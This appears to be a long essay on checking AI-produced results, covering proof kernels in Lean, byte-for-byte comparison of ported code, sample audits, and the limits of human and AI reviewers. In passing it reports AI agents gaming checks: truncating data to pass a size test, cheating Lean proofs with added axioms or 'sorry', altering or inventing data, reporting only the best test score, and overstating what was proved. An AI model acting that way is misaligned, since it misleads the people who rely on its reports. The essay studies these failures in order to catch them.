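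They still saw a use for step checks, which save work. In a chain of 100 steps that each go wrong 5% of the time, only 0.6% of runs contain no error. With a perfect check only at the end, a correct result would take about 169 full runs on average, or 16,900 steps. With a perfect check after each step, it would take about 105 steps.

### The missing 5

Suppose a program has to sort the numbers 5, 3, 5, 1 from smallest to largest and returns 1, 3, 5. An obvious check is whether each number is at least as large as the one before it. This output passes even though one of the 5s is missing, and an empty list would pass too.

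The specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing the same number of times. The input has two 5s and the output has one, so this check fails. The check has to count repeats, because one that only looked for each input number in the output would also accept 1, 3, 5. Only 1, 3, 5, 5 is both in order and a rearrangement of the input, so a user who runs both checks doesn't need to read the sorting program.

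A check built into a program can still be incomplete. Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, lets a programmer define a kind of list that can only hold numbers in order. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) use the list 1, 3, 5 as an example. A sorting function that has to return such a list can never return numbers out of order, but it could still lose the 5, because nothing in the definition requires the list to contain the same numbers as the input.

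A check that is enough to show a list of numbers was sorted correctly may not be enough for a table. Suppose an analyst wants a table of 120 hospitals sorted by their rate of falls, and the script sorts the column of rates without moving the hospitals' names. The rates would pass a check that they are in order and are a rearrangement of the original rates, but most of them would be next to the wrong hospital. To catch this error, the check has to compare whole rows with those in the original table.

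### When a complete check still misleads

A check has to be independent of the program that produced the result. If the sorting program drops repeated numbers while loading the file, it starts with 5, 3, 1. A checker that uses the program's copy of the input will find that 1, 3, 5 is in order and is a rearrangement of that copy. A checker will find the error only if it reads the original file. Similarly, in the falls example, an analyst who compares the final table with the agent's cleaned table won't see that twelve hospitals are missing, because neither table includes them.

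The check also has to run on the result people will use. A script's success in sorting last year's table is only indirect evidence that it sorted this year's correctly, because this year's may contain ties or blanks that last year's didn't. Running the two sorting checks on the new table takes a fraction of a second, and then nobody has to guess how similar the tables are.

If a check never accepts a wrong result, repeated attempts can't get one through. An agent could submit a thousand wrong lists, and the two sorting checks would reject them all. Retries matter when a check sometimes accepts a wrong result, as ordinary test suites do. Some excellent checks also do this by design. Suppose a checker needs to confirm that a large grid of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. It can pick a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times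 the same column. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B again, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh random columns reduce that chance to about one in a million. But if an agent submits 10,000 wrong grids, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1%. Forty rounds would lower that limit to about one in 100 million. The agent must not learn the columns in advance, or it could construct a wrong grid that passes.

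Checking the output cannot detect what the steps did elsewhere. The falls agent might calculate the correct rate of 4.2 but overwrite the original reports along the way, or upload them to an outside service. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked for an opinion on its 13-million-line, AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician ran the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all of a user's files. Users have to prevent such side effects by limiting what the agent can access before it starts work.

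### A browser component compared with its predecessor

The developers of Ladybird, an open-source web browser, had an unusually good oracle, or standard for checking results, when they replaced part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. The old part already worked, so the new one only had to behave the same way. This part reads JavaScript and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, the browser's founder, Kling (2026), describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate it from C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while doing it by hand would have taken Kling months.

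Kling required both versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. They did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard collection for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. This comparison is stricter than an ordinary test, which might only check that a program adding 2 and 2 returns 4. Comparing the bytecode also reveals a changed instruction that hasn't yet caused a wrong answer.

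People wrote the 65,359 tests to cover particular rules and past bugs, so the tests aren't a random sample of the JavaScript on the web. If they were, finding no differences would mean, with 95% confidence, that the two versions differ on fewer than about 1 in 22,000 programs. A browser also has to handle pages from attackers, who look for inputs that nobody tested.

Kling therefore browsed the web with both versions running side by side on every piece of JavaScript, which checks them on the actual inputs. Ladybird (2026) reported in its February newsletter that the new version was on by default and that users could turn on the side-by-side comparison with a setting. Anyone who leaves the comparison off relies on the tests and on other people's browsing.

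The comparison checks only whether the new version produces the same output as the old one, so it doesn't catch bugs that a faithful translation carries over. It doesn't cover speed, which Kling measured separately and found no worse. It also doesn't test memory safety, which was the reason for the move to Rust and depends on Rust's own rules.

Kling did more than compare the final results. He decided what to translate and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and then had different models look for mistakes. Nobody knows how the port would have turned out without this work, so the port isn't evidence that the final comparison is enough on its own. The work probably matters most for future changes to the code. Kling says that the Rust is intentionally close to the C++ and that much of it can be simpler once the team is comfortable retiring the old version. But retiring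 the old version also removes the reference for checking the Rust, so it would be safer to simplify first.

### Proofs that a small program can check

However many tests a comparison uses, some inputs remain untested. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. A person or an AI model searches for the proof and writes it down in full detail. Lean's kernel, a program of about 8,000 lines, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian compare the finished proof to a certificate, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on how complicated or unreliable the search was.

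A reader can therefore leave millions of lines of proof unread, but still has to examine the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An agent could cheat by adding the theorem itself as a new axiom, or by writing "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap in a proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any "sorry" appears in the list.

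The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called Comparator for checking them. According to Reservoir, Lean's catalogue of software packages, the user supplies a trusted file with the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks the untrusted proof against them. This prevents an agent from replacing the theorem with an easier one.

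The kernel can have bugs too, and a determined search might find one that lets a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding such bugs. In August 2026, Lean's creator, De Moura, published two accounts of kernel bugs, and by October Lean came with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in its code. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't completely independent, but a false theorem would still have to get past several programs written by different people.

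In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, recalls that mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to. When several kernels accept a proof, a mistake is now much more likely to be in the statement.

### What the compression proof covers

In a University of Minnesota talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) presented an AI-written version of zlib, a widely used data compression library. A general-purpose model translated zlib from C into Lean, got the translation to pass the test suite, and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, returns exactly the original.

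This is a strong guarantee, because no test suite could try every file of that size. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The agent in the TestJack audit made the opposite mistake, passing a size test by cutting off the end of the data. That agent's code would not satisfy the theorem, and the copying program would fail the size test, so each check catches an error that the other misses, as with order and rearrangement in the sorting example.

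The theorem also doesn't establish that other programs can open the compressed files. If the compressor and decompressor both implemented the zlib format with the same error, the decompressor would still recover the original data. Evidence of compatibility has to come from tests with files from other programs.

A short, slow program can also serve as the specification. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree of data. He then asked a model for a version that works differently internally, with a proof that both versions always give the same result. The model wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. This is the Ladybird comparison with a proof in place of the tests. It works when the short program is simple enough for a person to see that it's right.

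Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, is checked by both proof and testing. Freer and Subramanian report that it has a 1,700-line model in Lean with 5,700 lines of proofs, while the program that customers use has 15,700 lines of Rust. The proofs apply only to the model, so Amazon compares the model with the Rust program in 100 million tests every night. The Lean work found four bugs that testing had missed.

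### Statements that are easier to prove than the intended one

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A programmer who states this in Lean for natural numbers makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no correct proof of it exists.

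A mistake that makes a theorem's statement false tends to get noticed, because nobody can prove the statement and somebody eventually asks why. Weakening the statement by mistake only makes the proof easier, so the mistakes that remain in proved theorems will tend to be missing requirements or unnecessary assumptions.

AI models make such mistakes when they write specifications for software. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for this task, reports two examples from GPT-5.3 Codex. In one problem, a program had to find the rectangle with the lowest ratio of squared perimeter to area. The model's specification checked whether the output was a valid rectangle but not whether it had the lowest ratio, so a program that returned any valid rectangle could pass formal verification. In another problem, two numbers had to have no common factor, but the model checked only that they weren't both even,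 so its specification accepted 3 and 6.

Running a specification on examples can expose these gaps. *AfterVibe* (2026), a study of how to recover specifications from conversations with coding agents, notes that the benchmark caught errors this way that AI reviewers missed. The examples should include wrong outputs. A valid rectangle that isn't the best one would have exposed the first mistake, just as the list 1, 3, 5 exposes an incomplete check of sorting.

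A proof can also cover less of the task than its users assume. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language with tools for proving properties of programs. The software included FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. One routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The agents proved that the code had no run-time errors, and it passed the known-answer tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the fault.

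The most extreme case is a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about a number that is both less than 0 and greater than 0. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it is true, and Lean will accept a proof of any such conclusion.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot in real proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of a published formula that seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics. A later review of the proof found that two of its assumptions about a list of numbers contradicted each other. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

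Reading "only the statement" of a formal proof can be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. According to a Xena Project post, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the statement is right, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have done so. The best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably have made it false. But a successful proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

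### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The other two built on the first, so checking it would have kept the error out of them.

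About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena Project confirms that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is expected, because Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But it's weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. If errors were equally common in both groups, that error would have had about a 55% chance of falling in the group without code.

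The presence of Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean checked the main result. Xena Project counts 290 theorems in the release that come with code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI published the code as accompanying the papers and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" may assume that it does.

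The Xena Project proposes four questions for anyone who receives such code, summarised in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026): does the Lean statement match the claim, does the code compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? The Xena Project notes that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet worked through all four. Artificial Wasteland, a small website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

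Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster announced three Lean-verified results on fluid equations in September but held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Checking a final result gives evidence that the result is right, but the steps behind it may still be wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared models trained with feedback only on their final answers with models that also received feedback on each step. Both approaches produced similar rates of wrong final answers, and the answer-only approach needed less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a trained substitute for it. Among solutions with correct final answers, the team reduced the share with faulty reasoning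 from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%.

They advised relying on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and examining the process otherwise. They added that the steps can matter in themselves, for example in teaching. A pupil who copies a wrong method that happened to produce a correct answer may get the next problem wrong.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found the same gap in machine-checked mathematics, where a proof can pass the check even though the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and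 Lean accepted it.

The theorem is true, but the factorisation in the written proof is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. A user who saw only Lean's acceptance might conclude that the written proof was right.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. One lemma (an intermediate result) in the paper limits how quickly one function can vary, given information about four additional derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers accept that Lean has confirmed the theorem itself, and they don't claim that the paper's lemmas are false. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in new work can't rely on Lean's check of the theorem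 to confirm it.

They also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their argument applies to methods meant to work on every possible text, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version step by step.

In *KAPPA*, Wang (2026) built a system of agents that uses Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. It follows the paper's own proof instead of looking for a new one, compares each Lean statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and lists any results it had to assume. Wang tested it on the original versions of three published papers that were later publicly corrected. In all three, it found the known error at the step named in the correction, along with other problems that Wang confirmed by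 hand. When the same model used Lean without the system, it reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions of them. The test was small, but it suggests that checking the steps is practical when people will use the steps themselves.

The same limit applies to reused code. A sorting program that drops repeated numbers will sort 5, 3, 1 correctly, and both checks will confirm the output. If another analyst then uses the program on data with repeated numbers, it will lose some of them. The falls script could likewise produce the right rate in a year when every hospital sends a readable report, and the wrong one a year later when twelve send scans. Anyone who shares such a program should include the checks, so that the next user can run them on the new data.

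## If the final result cannot be checked, what should be reviewed, and by whom?

Two quick checks can show that a program sorted a list correctly, but a new research finding can rarely be checked so easily. Suppose a health authority wants to know whether a training course for nurses reduces patient falls. It has no older program to check the answer against, and "14% fewer falls" looks as reasonable as "no effect". The evidence for either result is in the steps that produced it, so someone has to review at least some of them.

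### Faults that don't show in the finished paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking a flattering metric, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test score. The systems might have memorized published results on a familiar problem, so the team invented a new problem, in which a model had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

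To detect leakage, the researchers made a known share of the test answers wrong. If 20% are wrong, a model that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, where the expected maximum was 70% or 80%. In those runs it had cut down the supplied data or made up its own, rather than training on the test data. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention that the data had been changed.

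One study tested for selective reporting by giving two AI research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, five finished experiments to choose from. It then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. A test score that helped pick the experiment no longer shows how well the method works on new data, and readers who see only the chosen experiment can't tell that this happened.

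Other choices were arbitrary, rather than ones that made the results look better. In 82% of the runs in which it chose benchmarks, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered.

The team then measured how well an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find each fault. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them. The reviewer judged every project from the paper alone, and again with the code and the system's logs.

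| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faults found, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

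Guessing would give 50% correct verdicts, so the paper alone was almost useless. Even with the logs and code, the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. The reviewer was also given a description of the fault to look for, which a reader of a new paper doesn't have. It was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better with or without the logs and code. But no model can find an experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it.

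Human reviewers of scientific papers may also leave code unchecked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI had done better only at checking the code.

### Choosing which steps to review

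The code and logs of one project can run to thousands of lines, so a reviewer still has to choose what to check. A sensible rule is to start with the steps where an error would change the conclusion, look plausible and be impossible to recover from later outputs. Extracting data from sources, excluding records, joining tables, converting units and choosing the metric often meet all three conditions. Cui and Alexander's appointments study supports starting with these steps, because small differences in preparing the data changed the size and sign of the estimate.

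Suppose the authority chose 40 of its 120 hospitals by lottery to run the nurses' course, and a year later an agent compares their fall rates with those of the other 80. The course made no difference, and both groups average 4.0 falls per 1,000 bed-days. But four of the course hospitals had a bad year, with a rate of 9, and published their reports late. The agent finds no data for these four and drops them. The remaining 36 average 3.4, so the course seems to have reduced falls by 14%.

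| Step | Possible error | Effect on the answer | Could someone find it from later outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract falls and bed-days | Reads the previous year's column | Can hide or invent an effect | No, the figures look normal |
| Exclude hospitals | Drops the four late reports | Invents a 14% reduction | No, the rows are gone |
| Join the data to the course list | Fails to match "St Mary's" with "Saint Mary's" and counts it as untrained | Shrinks any real effect | Only by counting the matches, which should come to 40 |
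| Convert units | Treats one month's bed-days as a year's | Makes a hospital's rate 12 times too high | Probably, because the rate stands out |
| Choose the metric | Tries five measures of falls and reports the best | Can invent an effect | No, unless the log lists all five |
| Draw the chart | Misspells a label | None | Yes |

The choice of metric is among the first things to review because trying several metrics makes a false finding much more likely. If the course has no effect and the five metrics are unrelated, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

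A reviewer could leave the chart code for later and cover most of this in an hour or so by reading the list of excluded hospitals with the reasons, opening a few original reports, counting the matches, and comparing the metric with the one the authority asked for.

The reviewer should be someone who knows how hospitals count falls, because the code alone doesn't show which definition is right. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with bugs planted in short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that broke a particular field's conventions, such as how insurers charge for part of a year, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. The test was very small, with five functions in each set, but the reason for the result is general: code can be free of programming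 errors and still calculate something other than what was asked for, such as a fall rate based on available bed-days.

### What a clean sample shows

Nobody will check thousands of extracted figures against their sources, but a reviewer can check a random sample to estimate a likely upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and a sample of 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 60 random items can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

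Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit, so a reviewer needs about 300 error-free items to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the sample of 60 contains one error, the limit rises to about 8%.

A limit of 5% still allows 120 wrong figures in a table of 2,400. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of errors, the limit rises to about 7%.

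Sampling is much worse at finding a rare error that does great damage. The original falls table has 240 figures, two for each hospital. Suppose one report gives the number of falls as "40.00", and the script ignores the decimal point and records 4,000. This error raises the regional rate from 4.2 to 7.5, but a random sample of 60 figures misses it three times out of four. Sorting the column by size would reveal it, so it makes sense to check all the extreme values and sample the rest. A sample drawn from the table also can't include a hospital that has no row, so finding missing hospitals requires a different kind of check.

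Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of programs on which lives depend. Such programs must almost never fail, and showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

### How much human reviewers catch

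The value of reviewing a sample depends on the reviewer, and people miss many errors in code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards.

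The team deliberately included equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and bugs they missed, so the 50% isn't a direct measurement, although the team also came across the two kinds about equally often while building the collection. Reviewers probably catch less than half of all bugs, because the collection can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. Human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs.

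Giving a human reviewer an AI-written review doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which such reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they were neither faster nor more confident.

Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold by April 2026, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented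 on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to be merged after the first human review.

It is harder to tell what harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mostly to safer changes, and that counting reversals misses many defects. For example, if a change introduces an error into a report and nobody notices, developers have no reason to reverse it.

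The evidence on over-reliance is less direct. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the surveyed developers worried that relying too much on AI makes reviews shallower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, skills a reviewer needs. They also weren't significantly faster on average. But learning a library is different from reviewing code, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and fatigue among the effects on reviewers that still need study.

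### Can anyone review this much code?

Some people conclude that human review of AI-written code can't work because agents write faster than people can read. Bodkin and colleagues call it meaningless to approve code without understanding it, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, explains why skimming is risky. A reviewer often knows which parts a colleague found difficult, but a model's code looks equally confident throughout. Any line might be wrong, and reading them all "scales terribly".

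JetBrains proposes matching review effort to risk. Its proposed tool starts with an overview of the whole change, then shows the files, and then individual pieces of code, with risk ratings for files and lines. The study behind it, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), developed the design with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 software professionals, 63% of whom expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. The survey didn't measure whether reviewers would catch more bugs. The tool's usefulness would also depend heavily on how the ratings are produced. A model that fails to detect that it has misread "bed-days" would rate that line low-risk, whereas a rule that marks every exclusion as high-risk doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

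Yang and colleagues would let AI write and review code without a person only when a change is narrow and little depends on it. They advise teams to split large changes and to have people look more closely at changes that mix several kinds of work, because AI reviewers caught fewer bugs in both cases.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking a sample of people's understanding instead of all the code. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors pick an important piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much like a thesis defence. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, but the proposal cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred to automation less.

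The objection is a convincing reason not to review all the code, but a weaker one against reviewing selected parts. The analysis of the nurses' course might have a thousand lines of code, yet most of the risk lies in a handful of decisions that one person can examine in an hour. But in a large program that runs for years, serious bugs can be almost anywhere, and no one has yet shown that any framework lets a person find them by reading a small part of the code.

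### AI reviewers

Companies already use AI for much of this reading. At the company that He et al. studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments on 71.9% of the changes. It took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so on 47.7%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines and more required knowledge of the project. The test didn't count false alarms.

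The AI reviewers usually opened the right file but often failed to identify the bug. Across the six leading models, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading, and only 8% of their actions involved running code. Text describing the code also misled them. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both said what the code was meant to do.

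AI reviewers did far worse when they had to accept or reject code outright. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones. The lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. When a wrong and a correct answer to the same request came from the same author, reviewers accepted the correct one and rejected the wrong one in only 4–19% of cases.

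The results probably differ from Yang and colleagues' partly because listing problems is easier than deciding whether to approve the code. A reviewer that lists six concerns gets credit if one is the real bug, even if it would have approved the code. According to the study, its result depends on the information the reviewers received.

An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval, especially when they come with evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a change included a specific input with its output, or a command with its result. A person can rerun either in a minute without trusting the reviewer, while an approval gives them nothing similar to run.

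### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of missed errors, but less than it would if misses were independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second instead misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 18% get past both (0.3 × 0.6).

In Yang and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 5 was more likely to miss a bug if human reviewers had missed it too. It missed 36% of the bugs they had missed and about 20% of those they had caught. Both missed 17.9% of all the bugs, compared with the 14% expected if their misses had been independent. Together they still found 82.1%, more than either did alone.

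AI models also make the same errors as one another more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

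Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore not make better independent checkers. A model whose answers were used to grade other models gave too much credit to those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The study used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for code review.

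Yang and colleagues tested the same idea on code by having GPT-5.6 Sol combine three separate reviews into one. The combined review found 60.8% of the bugs when all three reviews came from that model and 59.8% when they came from three different models, compared with 57.3% for a single review. Asking the one model for a more complete list raised the figure to 62.7% and cost slightly less than the ordinary single review.

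Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a study of 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% when they all read the same evidence, but 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. For the nurses' course, a second reviewer would therefore help more by reading the hospitals' original reports than by reading the agent's table.

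### Writing the program more than once

Someone can write a program again independently and compare the results instead of reviewing the original. Engineers have long used this method, called N-version programming, in critical systems. Several teams write programs from one specification, and the computer uses the result that most of the programs produce. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

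In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and checked its answers against those of a heavily tested 28th program. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with shared failures.

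About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and 0 degrees if it lies at an end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The specification was clear, so Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

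In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed together on 429, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

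Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times on average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one, so voting helped much less than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

Voting always produces an answer, even when the programs disagree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, treat disagreement as a warning. They asked a model for ten programs for the same task, ran them on 1,000 generated inputs, and looked for any difference in the outputs. This needs no oracle, because if two programs give different outputs for the same input and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong.

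The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Two programs can differ on an input only if at least one is wrong, so the rate at which they differ is at most twice their average error rate. If random pairs disagree on 10% of inputs, the programs must be wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average.

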